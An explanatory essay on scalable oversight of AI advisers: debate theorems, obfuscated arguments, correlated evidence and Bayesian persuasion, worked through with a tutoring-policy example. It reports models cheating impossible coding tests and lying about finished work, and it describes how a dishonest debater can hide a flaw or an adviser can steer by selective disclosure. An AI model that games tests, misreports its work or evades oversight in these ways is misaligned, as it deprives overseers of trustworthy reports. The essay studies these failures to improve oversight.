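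Carlsmith doubts that help from AI can always make up for a lack of expertise. He doesn't expect a large team of ordinary online workers to be able to judge new string theory research, even with the task split into small pieces and AI debates to listen to. String theorists might likewise be unable to judge superhuman work. Overall, he thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is also plausible.

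### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues worry that plans like Carlsmith's could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage them. In the version they describe, AI systems help to estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. The estimate could look convincing and still be badly wrong. Human research contains errors as well, but they give several reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find:

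- Training on approval gets rid of the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones that they miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. A system writing a test for scheming might call the file "scheming_test.py", for example, which could tell the model being tested what the test is for.
- Copies of the same model share weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so they are likely to get the same things wrong.
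- AI systems can produce research so quickly that reviewers have to rush, and a conclusion may rest on far more studies than anyone can compare.
- Some research may depend on concepts or patterns that people can't follow at all.

Some of these arguments have better evidence than others. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the point about approval, because raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The claim about research that people can't follow is mostly about future systems, so evidence for it is harder to find.

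Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the work in 29% of samples. These results show that AI systems misreport their work. Greenblatt of Redwood Research also found this, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But the developers' testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so the lies were easy to catch, and the tests didn't measure how often a careful reviewer would be fooled. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the errors left in human and AI work after the same review.

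In *Alignment is not solved*, a post published after his talk, Leike wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing their scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than ever, partly because he saw ways around the problem. Researchers can already measure progress in some areas with a score, and could write detailed marking criteria in others. AI systems could also try many ideas, pick out the interesting results and replicate them many times.

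One commenter on the post objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to repeat the same ones. They added that even a routine coding task involves dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot. Leike replied that people would still review the important results, and that most of these judgement calls probably don't matter much. He may be right about most of them, but in the tutoring report one such call decides whether pupils appear to gain four months or one, and the official doesn't know in advance which calls matter.

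Flaws that nobody points out matter a lot. Bowkis and colleagues could agree with Leike that people can often confirm a flaw once they see it. But a critic that is a copy of the adviser may miss the same flaw the adviser missed.

### Checks that are dangerous to run

Sometimes a good test exists, but nobody can safely use it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients directly shows whether it works, but a patient could die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

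Companies that want productive AI systems can often get feedback that is fairly direct and safe. A document about company culture, for example, may eventually affect profits, even if nobody can say exactly what makes such a document good. Alignment researchers can't release a superintelligent system to find out whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to use indirect tests. Griffin warns against the obvious one, which is to train AI systems to produce research that looks good to human reviewers.

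Griffin thinks this could make alignment research harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable. AI systems might then advance faster than researchers learn to control them, even if alignment is solvable in principle. He says his note contains little that is new, and he leaves open whether researchers can find alignment tasks with safer and more direct feedback.

### Ten studies that share a flaw

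Even if each study is sound by its own standards, an adviser can go wrong when combining their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but they are correlated evidence if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong together.

The same thing could happen with tutoring. To use made-up numbers, suppose the official thinks tutoring is as likely to work as not, and the adviser shows her ten studies that all favour it. Each study would favour tutoring with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that tutoring works, so ten raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1, a probability of about 99.9%.

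Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the studies share a flaw. Perhaps they all counted only the pupils who attended most sessions, and those pupils would have improved anyway. With the flaw, each study favours tutoring with probability 0.8 whether or not it works. The odds after ten favourable studies are then

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 4.98

or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. The first term in the denominator covers the case where the studies have no flaw and all ten came out in favour by bad luck. It soon becomes tiny as the number of studies grows. The second term covers the case where the flaw produced the results, and more studies don't make it any smaller relative to the numerator. The odds can therefore never go above 1/0.2, or 5 to 1.

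| Studies in favour | Probability that tutoring works, if the studies are independent | Probability with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 83.3% |

The ten results also raise the probability of the flaw from 20% to about 33%, because it would help explain why every study came out the same way. Ninety more studies of the same type would give the official almost no further evidence. One favourable study that can't have the flaw, perhaps because it counted every pupil who was offered a place, would again double the odds that the studies' conclusion is right, bringing its probability to about 91%. She could also look for the flaw directly. If that reduced the flaw's initial probability from 20% to 5%, the original ten studies would make the probability that their conclusion is right about 95%.

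In practice, unlike in this example, she may not know what the flaw might be or how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues list three places where shared errors can come from: the AI systems, the human reviewers, and the assumptions and methods of the research. A technique shared by two papers is easy to notice, but other connections are hidden. Papers can even be dependent as a group when no two of them depend on each other. One discovery can also undermine many papers if they all assumed that something wouldn't happen.

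An adviser could avoid some of this by choosing a few key studies, but then the official has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest mapping the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which. Another of their ideas is to have an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings, which would leave people with much less to read. Developers would score the new studies by how well another system could predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original studies share a flaw, new studies that score perfectly may well reproduce it.

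### Two objections to splitting up the question

Bowkis and colleagues object that when amplification or debate splits up a hard question, some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement. For tutoring, one such question is how well the results of a trial in inner-city schools would apply to rural ones. Experts could disagree about this as much as about the whole programme. If the official gets it wrong, every conclusion that depends on it may be wrong too.

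They accept that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The official might find it easier to compare two types of school than to decide whether to spend £400 million. Nobody knows how often this is true of research questions.

As with whole reports, asking more people helps only with random errors on these parts. Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treat the human judge as a source that a debate procedure can consult repeatedly but can't see inside. If each of five officials has a 70% chance of being right, and they err independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. But on a sub-question that misleads most people, each might have only a 30% chance. The majority would then be right about 16% of the time, and adding more officials would lower that further.

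In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Hilton and Irving propose, as a partial fix, designing debates that can tolerate some of these errors, as long as there aren't too many in unknown places. This might protect the official if an occasional sub-question misled her, but it would help less if the minister's speech had influenced her judgement on most of them.

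The other objection is that the answers are hard to combine. In a standard debate, a claim follows logically from its sub-claims, so it is true if they all are. Answers about policy and research are usually probabilities, and the official can't combine them correctly unless she knows how they are connected. Suppose the programme will succeed only if enough tutors apply, enough pupils attend and the tutors stay for the whole year, and she gives each of these an 80% chance. If they are independent, the programme has about a 51% chance of success. If all three depend entirely on whether the pay is high enough, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%. Treating connected answers as independent made the official too confident in the example of the ten studies, but here it makes her not confident enough, so she can't correct for it just by being more cautious.

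In a debate, adviser B could argue about these connections and would have a reason to point out that ten studies share an assumption. That helps if B knows about the assumption and the official can judge how much it matters. Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing method handles the problem well enough. They propose testing new methods on questions where experts know the answer and the judges don't.

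### Training on checkable tasks

Developers could instead train an adviser only on tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, they could have it predict the results of finished education trials, keeping those results out of its training data. If it became very good at this, the ministry might trust its forecast for the national tutoring programme.

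A system that predicts trials well may have learned a lot about what helps pupils, which is some reason for hope. AI systems also already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't count this as evidence that a skill will carry over to tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers can train on their judgements.

Carlsmith suggests testing how well a skill carries over to harder problems. Suppose researchers can check physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on level 2 would produce good answers on level 3. He adds that the test fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the results.

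Even a system that isn't manipulating anything may have learned to give the answer that the checkers will accept rather than the right answer. The two are nearly equivalent at levels 1 and 2 but can differ at level 3, so results from the easier levels can't show which the system has learned to give. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that people can't measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if they can't evaluate the task. Their example is a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests are bad at measuring honesty, the model may predict their results perfectly without learning how to design a better test.

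They are less worried that performance will drop between training and use, since developers can keep training the system while people use it. To find out whether a skill carries over from checkable tasks to hard ones, researchers would need either a detailed theory of how AI systems generalise or a better way to evaluate the hard task. Debate and amplification are meant to provide that better evaluation, so researchers may need them to show that training on checkable tasks works.

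Finished research allows a partial test of an AI adviser, because the model hasn't seen results published after its training data ends. The ministry could compare the adviser's predictions with the results of recent trials, including some large ones. But few countries have run a tutoring programme for a million pupils, so the ministry would have little chance to test predictions about a programme of that size.

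### From AI safety research to policy

The worry about approval applies to policy at least as much as to AI safety, because safety researchers usually want to know whether a system is dangerous, whereas a minister who has already promised tutoring may want a particular answer. Shared weights are also a problem if the ministry, the treasury and the universities all consult the same model, because their agreement could look like three independent opinions when it is closer to one. The official can also ask people who haven't used the model, though those people may share some of its assumptions.

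The argument about reasoning that people can't follow is weaker here because tutor supply, attendance and test scores are familiar ideas. The ministry can also refuse advice it doesn't understand, though it may lose some good advice that way. Scientists may meet such reasoning more often, but they can sometimes test its predictions in a laboratory or check a proof by computer.

Griffin's argument holds for some policies but not others. A tutoring pilot would take some money and pupils' time, and the ministry could stop it if it went badly. But a government couldn't safely remove deposit insurance to test whether its banks would survive a panic without it. For decisions like that, policy has much the same problem as AI safety.

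In AI safety, each system may also help to assess the next one, so an undetected error can affect every later system. A tutoring programme does not require such a chain, but the ministry could accidentally create a small one if it asked the same adviser to recommend the programme, design the pilot and interpret the results.

Carlsmith is encouraged that companies need to solve many of the same evaluation problems before they can automate profitable work, such as finding cures for cancer. This is less encouraging for policy advice, because a customer who can't tell good advice from bad may pay the same for either. His plan to begin with checkable research suits the tutoring trials and the cost estimates. But the ministry's recommendation also depends on how far average scores should be allowed to fall in exchange for a smaller gap between rich and poor pupils, which the ministry can't determine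 by experiment.

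## What has been proved about debate

Computer scientists have also proved theorems about debate. They describe the debaters and the judge mathematically, make assumptions about them, and work out how much checking is enough to expose a false claim. If the proof is correct, the result holds for every debate that meets the assumptions. The first theorem, from 2018, assumed AI systems far more powerful than any real ones. Later theorems assume less about the systems but restrict which arguments the method can handle.

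### Turning a debate into mathematics

The models start from a claim that is either true or false, such as "most trials found that tutoring helps". Adviser A defends it against adviser B by splitting it into smaller and smaller claims, until a person can judge them. In the models, both advisers and the judge are computer programs, so a theorist can count the steps each one takes.

The model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one small yes-or-no question at a time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the advisers can consult the oracle too, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so the number of those questions measures how much of the official's time a debate uses.

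A set of rules for a debate, or protocol, should have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest A wins no matter what B does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest B wins no matter what A does.

Theorists also ask how fast the work grows as questions get longer. They count a method as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length 100, a polynomial method might take 100² = 10,000 steps, while an exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

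### Advisers with unlimited computing power

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about which questions debate could help a judge settle. A judge who works alone in polynomial time can settle only questions that are easy to answer. With one adviser, she can also settle questions whose answers, like a school timetable, are hard to find but easy to check. Each further turn of debate adds harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on its length.

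The proof is short because a debate has the same form as a PSPACE question. A wins if it has an opening statement such that, whatever B replies, A has a further statement, and so on, until the judge's program outputs "yes". Theorists already knew that any PSPACE question can be written in this form. Later work showed that cross-examination extends the result to a larger class, in which the proof of an answer can be exponentially long.

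Both results assume that the advisers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the earlier dispute over the cost of 10,000 schools, B could point to the half with the wrong total because B could work out the correct total. The theorem also replaces the human judge with a program that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

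### Flaws that nobody can find

Real advisers have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up when people debated physics questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. B can quickly establish that the claim is false, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To say which of these claims is false, B would have to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that quickly. If B guesses a range, A splits it into ten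 more.

A liar can build a similar argument for an ordinary claim. Suppose A wants to defend the false claim that the tutoring programme will succeed. It picks something that nobody knows and that is about as likely as not, such as whether 20,000 retired teachers would apply to be tutors. It then makes two sub-claims:

- 20,000 retired teachers would apply.
- If 20,000 retired teachers would apply, the programme will succeed.

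In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two sub-claims is therefore false, but neither adviser can tell which. A can split each sub-claim again the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 sub-claims, only one of which is false.

B can truthfully tell the official that something in the argument is wrong but that it doesn't know what. But a dishonest B could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. If the official spot-checked a few steps, she would almost certainly find nothing wrong in either case. She also can't reject every long argument, since many true conclusions need one. Amplification has the same weakness, because its answer can depend on a sub-question that the model can't answer.

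### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2023 by requiring A to write out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. B reads the steps, predicts what a person would say about each, and points to one that is wrong. The judge then asks people about that step alone. Their protocol is called doubly-efficient debate because the honest adviser and the judge both have to do only a feasible amount of work. An honest adviser can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

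The motivating example is a law drafted by an AI system, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the law was. The theorems also cover cases where the AI system proposes a plan and then argues that it would have the desired effect, which is close to what the ministry's adviser does.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper includes a version in which the oracle's answers are partly random. This version works only if a small shift in how often people answer "yes" changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements still doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be huge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version in which the judge settles a disputed step by taking 192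 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, which is many millions even when K is 1. Theorists seldom try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

A more basic limit is that A has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be quite short in a form an AI system could judge but far too long to write out in a form people could judge. An experienced researcher may see within a minute that a tutoring trial is unreliable. To justify this to the official, she might have to explain how schools recruit pupils, why some drop out and how that affects the averages, and then defend each point. If the adviser's judgement rests on patterns in thousands of studies, the full explanation could be too long for anyone to produce.

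### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues use in their safety case sketch, appeared as a preprint in 2025. A, the prover, can again leave most of the argument unwritten. B, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for the sub-claims instead of finding the false one. A then picks a sub-claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and so on until they reach a question that a person can judge.

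Suppose A has split a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and nobody can tell which one is false. B gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance, which is consistent because exactly one sub-claim is false. A has to bet against one of these estimates. If it bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten, when the sub-claim is true, and loses 0.9 points the other time. On average it gains nothing, so the obfuscation no longer helps A.

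B could also try to cheat by giving a true claim a low probability. The rules reward A for spotting when B's estimate for a claim doesn't fit its estimates for the sub-claims. The available reward grows each round, so if B lies at the start and has to give honest estimates later, A wins back more than it lost.

This works only if the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are arranged. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be arranged so that exactly one is always wrong. B could then defeat a true claim with estimates that are each only slightly off. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are this delicate, so it rejects both. True claims therefore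 need stable arguments to be accepted, but a false claim should lose on average even without stability.

The guarantee has several other limits:

- **It is an average over many questions.** Under the theorem's conditions, A answers all but a small share of questions correctly, but the tutoring question could be one of the exceptions.
- **B's work grows very fast with the number of sub-claims.** One factor in the bound is 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.
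- **The proof shows that a good enough B exists, not how to get one.** It constructs B using a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so nobody could run it. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar B.

The preprint also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and joined the July 2026 revision as co-authors. Specialists needed time to catch this subtle mistake even in mathematics, where correctness is unusually easy to check.

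### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. In its example, an AI system doing social science research makes a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it.

Suppose there are 120 studies of tutoring, and A says that 80 of them, or two thirds, support the claim. The official can't read them all, and B may not know which ones A has misreported. But if the claim is false, at most 60 studies really support it, so A must have misreported at least 20. That is a sixth of all the studies and a quarter of the 80 supposed supporters. If B picks one of the 80 at random, it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. With eleven independent picks, the chance of finding at least one is

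1 − (3/4)¹¹ ≈ 96%

Now suppose A says that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim. A single misreported study would overturn this majority, and a random pick from the 50 would find it only 2% of the time. B would have to check nearly all of them to be confident. The protocol therefore lets B object that the claim is too sensitive. A then loses at once, even if it was telling the truth.

Fractional block sensitivity measures the difference between these two cases. A sensitive block is a set of A's answers that would overturn the main claim if they were all wrong. In the example with 120 studies, any 20 of the 80 supporters form one. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight. In this example, giving each supporter a weight of 1/20 achieves the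 smallest total, so ρ = 80/20 = 4. With 50 supporters out of 99, each supporter is a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

B can also use the weights to sample, picking each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, A's wrong answers must form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. B therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in their revised paper that ρ-stability and a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ are the same condition.

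The table applies this to several claims. The last two columns give the chance of picking a wrong answer when the claim is false by the smallest possible margin.

| A's claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | One check | Eleven independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 120 studies support it | 30 | 3 | 33% | 99% |
| 80 of 120 studies support it | 20 | 4 | 25% | 96% |
| 12 of 20 trials support it | 2 | 6 | 17% | 87% |
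| 66 of 120 studies support it | 6 | 11 | 9% | 65% |
| All 20 steps of an argument are right | 1 | 20 | 5% | 43% |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 1 | 50 | 2% | 20% |

A can sometimes still defend a true claim with a large ρ by restating it with a margin. If 50 of 99 studies support tutoring, A could claim that between 45 and 55 do. Overturning that claim takes at least six errors in the same direction, so each of the 99 answers needs a weight of 1/6, and ρ falls from 50 to 16.5. The restated claim also describes the evidence more fairly than "most studies support tutoring".

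### What the checking costs

Deciding whether even one study is correct may be too hard for the official, so A splits that question too. If A's answer at one level is wrong, B has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another wrong answer at the next level. B has to succeed at every level, so in an argument with d levels, its chance of reaching a small question that A has answered wrongly is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and about 200 repetitions of the debate would catch a false claim 96% of the time. If every question split into 120 parts, checking everything would mean judging 120³ questions, or about 1.7 million. With ρ = 50, the chance per debate would be only 1 in 125,000.

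Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. Even with advantages such as an honest B, the complete argument and unlimited conversation with A, the checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ answers from the oracle to keep its error rate at or below e. This is because a liar can put its errors wherever the checker is least likely to look. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58 answers, including B's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can work with a single question to a real person, but B then has to go through the entire argument.

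The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box and that all the smallest questions are different. For ordinary computations, theorists have found much stronger protocols by using the judge's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they hope a milder relaxation might help. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for adviser B by adding other conditions. Its method works if the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in a small share of the oracle's answers, a condition similar to stability. It also works if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but human judgement is unlikely to do that.

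### When honesty is the best strategy

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy: an adviser can't do better by lying, whatever the other adviser does. This result assumes that an honest A can find a stable way to split its claim and answer all the sub-claims, and that B gets enough repetitions.

Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, called a Stackelberg equilibrium. For every dishonest strategy A might choose, B has some strategy that stops it from earning more reward than honesty, but B may need a different one each time. Honesty is A's best choice only if B has already adapted to whatever A is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times in training for each update of A. If B falls behind, A may get more reward by lying for a while.

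With a dominant strategy, B can follow the same sampling rule whatever strategy A uses. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they haven't tested it on AI systems. Their guarantee also holds for each individual question, which matters to a ministry that has only one £400 million decision to make.

### What the advisers have to learn

These theorems compare strategies when the judge's behaviour is fixed. But a developer has to train the advisers, who begin without knowing what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In each round, A receives a question and proposes an answer, the two advisers exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the advisers the right answer, so they have to learn it from the verdicts.

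Lechner and colleagues first consider advisers that cooperate to learn as fast as possible. They define the debate learning dimension as the largest number of wrong answers that a sequence of questions can force on the best possible learner that makes no random choices. If this number is infinite, no such learner can keep its wrong answers below a fixed limit.

Opposed advisers can do much worse, depending on what the developer rewards. Suppose developers judge B by its number of defeats in the worst case. In that case, A always makes an argument that nobody can refute, and B loses every round whatever it does. Every strategy then scores equally badly, so B has no reason to try. In one constructed example with such a B, A is wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average but loses at most 1.5 debates on average. A developer who looked only at A's win rate would think that training had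 gone almost perfectly.

Lechner and colleagues count only the defeats that B could have avoided, which they call B's regret. The two advisers' combined regret is then an upper limit on the number of wrong answers. But in another constructed example, opposed advisers that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The researchers suggest that developers explore cooperation as well as competition. However, cooperating advisers could agree on a lie, and the new model avoids this only by assuming that both want to find the truth.

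The paper's results on fallible judges are more worrying. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, a learner that sees the right answers afterwards can usually keep its extra mistakes to about k in the long run. In some cases of debate, the number of mistakes grows like k times the debate learning dimension. Poor training methods can't fully explain this, because the bound applies to every possible learner in those cases.

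### Do the assumptions hold for policy advice?

All these protocols need a rule for combining sub-claims that everyone accepts before the debate begins. For the tutoring report, A might propose that the programme should go ahead if most trials found large gains. Twelve of the twenty did, so ρ is 6 and a few checks would probably confirm that A has reported them correctly. But those twelve trials were small, and the eight large ones found very little. A rule that weighted trials by their number of pupils would give the opposite answer. The theorem would hold under either rule, so the ministry can't use it to choose between them. The ministry could at least choose the rule before it asks for the report. To decide between higher average scores and a smaller gap between rich and poor pupils, it would have to turn its own priorities into a rule.

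The rule also has to cover trials that A leaves out. Suppose 80 of the 120 studies on A's list support the claim, and a public register contains 10,000 other education studies. If 40 of those were unfavourable tutoring trials, A's majority would disappear. Claiming that the list is complete would give a ρ of 10,000, because a single missing trial would make the claim false. Claiming that fewer than 40 trials are missing is more useful, and gives a ρ of 10,000/40 = 250. If that claim were false, about 800 random checks of the register would expose it 96% of the time, and an AI system could easily do that many. The checks would miss trials that researchers never registered, and even a complete and accurate list could mislead the ministry if its studies are correlated evidence.

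Another assumption is that each of the smallest questions has a yes-or-no answer. Whether a trial counts as support can then depend on the ministry's cut-off. If the ministry counts only gains of at least two months, a trial that estimates pupils gained 1.9 months becomes a "no" and one that estimates 2.1 becomes a "yes", even though the difference may be due to chance. Prover-estimator debate uses probabilities, but each is the probability that a yes-or-no statement is true. The ministry could have the advisers debate several cut-offs and see whether the conclusion changes.

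The hardest assumption to meet is that people judge the smallest questions correctly. In the proofs, the oracle's answer to a small question is correct by definition. If officials consistently treat pupils who attended most sessions as typical of all pupils, the method will reproduce their mistake. At best, the debate reaches the conclusion people would reach if they judged every step themselves. Holland and colleagues note that even then, the advisers can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

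Random mistakes by the judge can also make an honest A fail. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, A has to win all 200 debates. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest A in 1% of debates, A will lose at least one about 87% of the time. The ministry could allow A a few defeats. An honest A would lose about 1% of its debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so roughly 800 debates would usually be enough to tell them apart. This works only if the judge's mistakes are random and the ministry knows her error rate on questions whose right answers it doesn't have.

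## What theory says about an adviser who tells no lies

Debate protocols are designed to expose false statements, but an adviser that never makes one can still influence a decision by choosing what to investigate and which facts to report. Economists had learned a good deal about this influence before AI advisers existed, using examples such as prosecutors, lobbyists and drug companies.

### Choosing the trial

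In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, and the same numbers can be used for an adviser trying to convince a minister. Suppose the minister funds a scheme only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to work. She and the adviser both initially put the chance at 30%. The adviser wants the scheme funded whether or not it works. The adviser can design the trial but must report the result truthfully, and the minister knows the design.

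Without a trial, the minister would fund nothing. With a perfect trial, she would fund the 30% of schemes that work. The adviser can double the share she funds with a more lenient trial, one that passes every scheme that works and 3/7 of those that don't. Out of 100 schemes, all 30 that work pass, and so do 30 of the 70 that don't. A scheme that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to work, and the minister funds all 60.

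She funds the 60 schemes that pass even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 work and that the adviser chose the trial to get as much funding as possible. She isn't making a mistake, because a pass does raise the chance that a scheme works from 30% to 50%. But the trial doesn't make her right more often. If she refused all 100 schemes, she would be right about 70 of them. With the trial, she is right about the 40 she refuses and 30 of the 60 she funds, which is also 70.

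Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a trial can lead a rational minister to any set of beliefs that average out, weighted by their probabilities, to the belief she held before. Here her belief ends up at 0% in 40 of 100 cases and at 50% in the other 60, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The adviser loses nothing when a trial fails, because she wouldn't have funded the scheme at 30% either. It therefore designs the trial so that failure lowers her belief to zero and success raises it just enough for her to fund the scheme. If she starts at a probability p and needs a higher probability t, the adviser can get funding with a probability of up to p/t.

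She could demand stronger evidence. If she funds only schemes that are at least 75% likely to work, the adviser can get at most 40 funded, of which 10 fail, so she is right about 90 of the 100. This works only if the adviser believes she will stick to the threshold, which the adviser may doubt because she would prefer to fund a scheme that is 60% likely to work. If she insisted on certainty, she would fund nothing, because that would require a perfect trial and no real trial of tutoring is perfect.

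A weak second check also helps. Suppose she can ask a school inspector who judges schemes correctly 60% of the time. After the lenient trial, an unfavourable opinion would lower the chance that a passing scheme works from 50% to 40%, and she would refuse it. An adviser that expects this does best with a trial after which a passing scheme is 60% likely to work, so that an unfavourable opinion leaves the chance at 50%. Such a trial can pass only 20 failing schemes, so she is now right about 80 of the 100, even though the inspector's opinion never changes her decision.

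Or she could avoid the all-or-nothing decision by spending £400 million multiplied by the probability of success. Average spending would then be £120 million whatever trial the adviser designed, compared with £240 million for the lenient trial under the 50% rule. A pilot that grows as the evidence improves roughly follows this approach, but it only suits programmes that still make sense at a small size.

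Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician choosing the level of a policy. The lobbyist's favourite level is a weighted average of the best level for society and a fixed, more extreme one. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if society's best level has more than half the weight, and with no study if it has less than half. How extreme the fixed level is makes no difference. In reality, industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the audience isn't fully rational, lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or real interests differ from those in the example.

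### Knowing which trial the adviser ran

The 60% figure depends on the minister knowing the design and the adviser being unable to distort the result. Public registration of clinical trials comes close to this, because researchers have to register the design before they enrol any patients. The possible outcomes would stay the same even if the adviser could withhold some results, as long as the minister knew which trial it ran and could verify whatever it reported.

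Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would get the adviser more funding from a rational minister. This includes lying, because she would take the possibility of lies into account. An adviser that regularly got more than 60% of such schemes funded would therefore be exploiting some failure in her reasoning.

An AI adviser can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon and report one, so the minister often won't know what else it tried. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a similar situation in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their adviser publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and disclose only some of the results. If the minister is uncertain enough about how many more it can run, and if hidden experiments would have helped the adviser after its best public one, the adviser does worse than it would with full commitment.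 An adviser may therefore gain influence by proving that it ran nothing else, for example with the uneditable record that process supervision needs.

### When a rival brings out the facts

Now suppose that adviser B wants the minister to refuse and can run any test that A can. After A's lenient trial, a passing scheme is 50% likely to work. B can add a test that usually lowers the chance to just below 50%, and she then refuses. A would then want to add another test. As long as any doubt remains, one of them can gain by revealing more, so the only stable outcome is that she learns which schemes work. She funds the 30 of the 100 that work and refuses the rest.

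The belief that competition brings out the facts is much older than this model and underlies adversarial courts and press freedom. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined it for cases where the decision maker can verify what advisers report. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated minister may not need a second adviser. If she knows that the adviser has figures on tutor supply and would have reported them if they were good, she can infer from its silence that they are bad.

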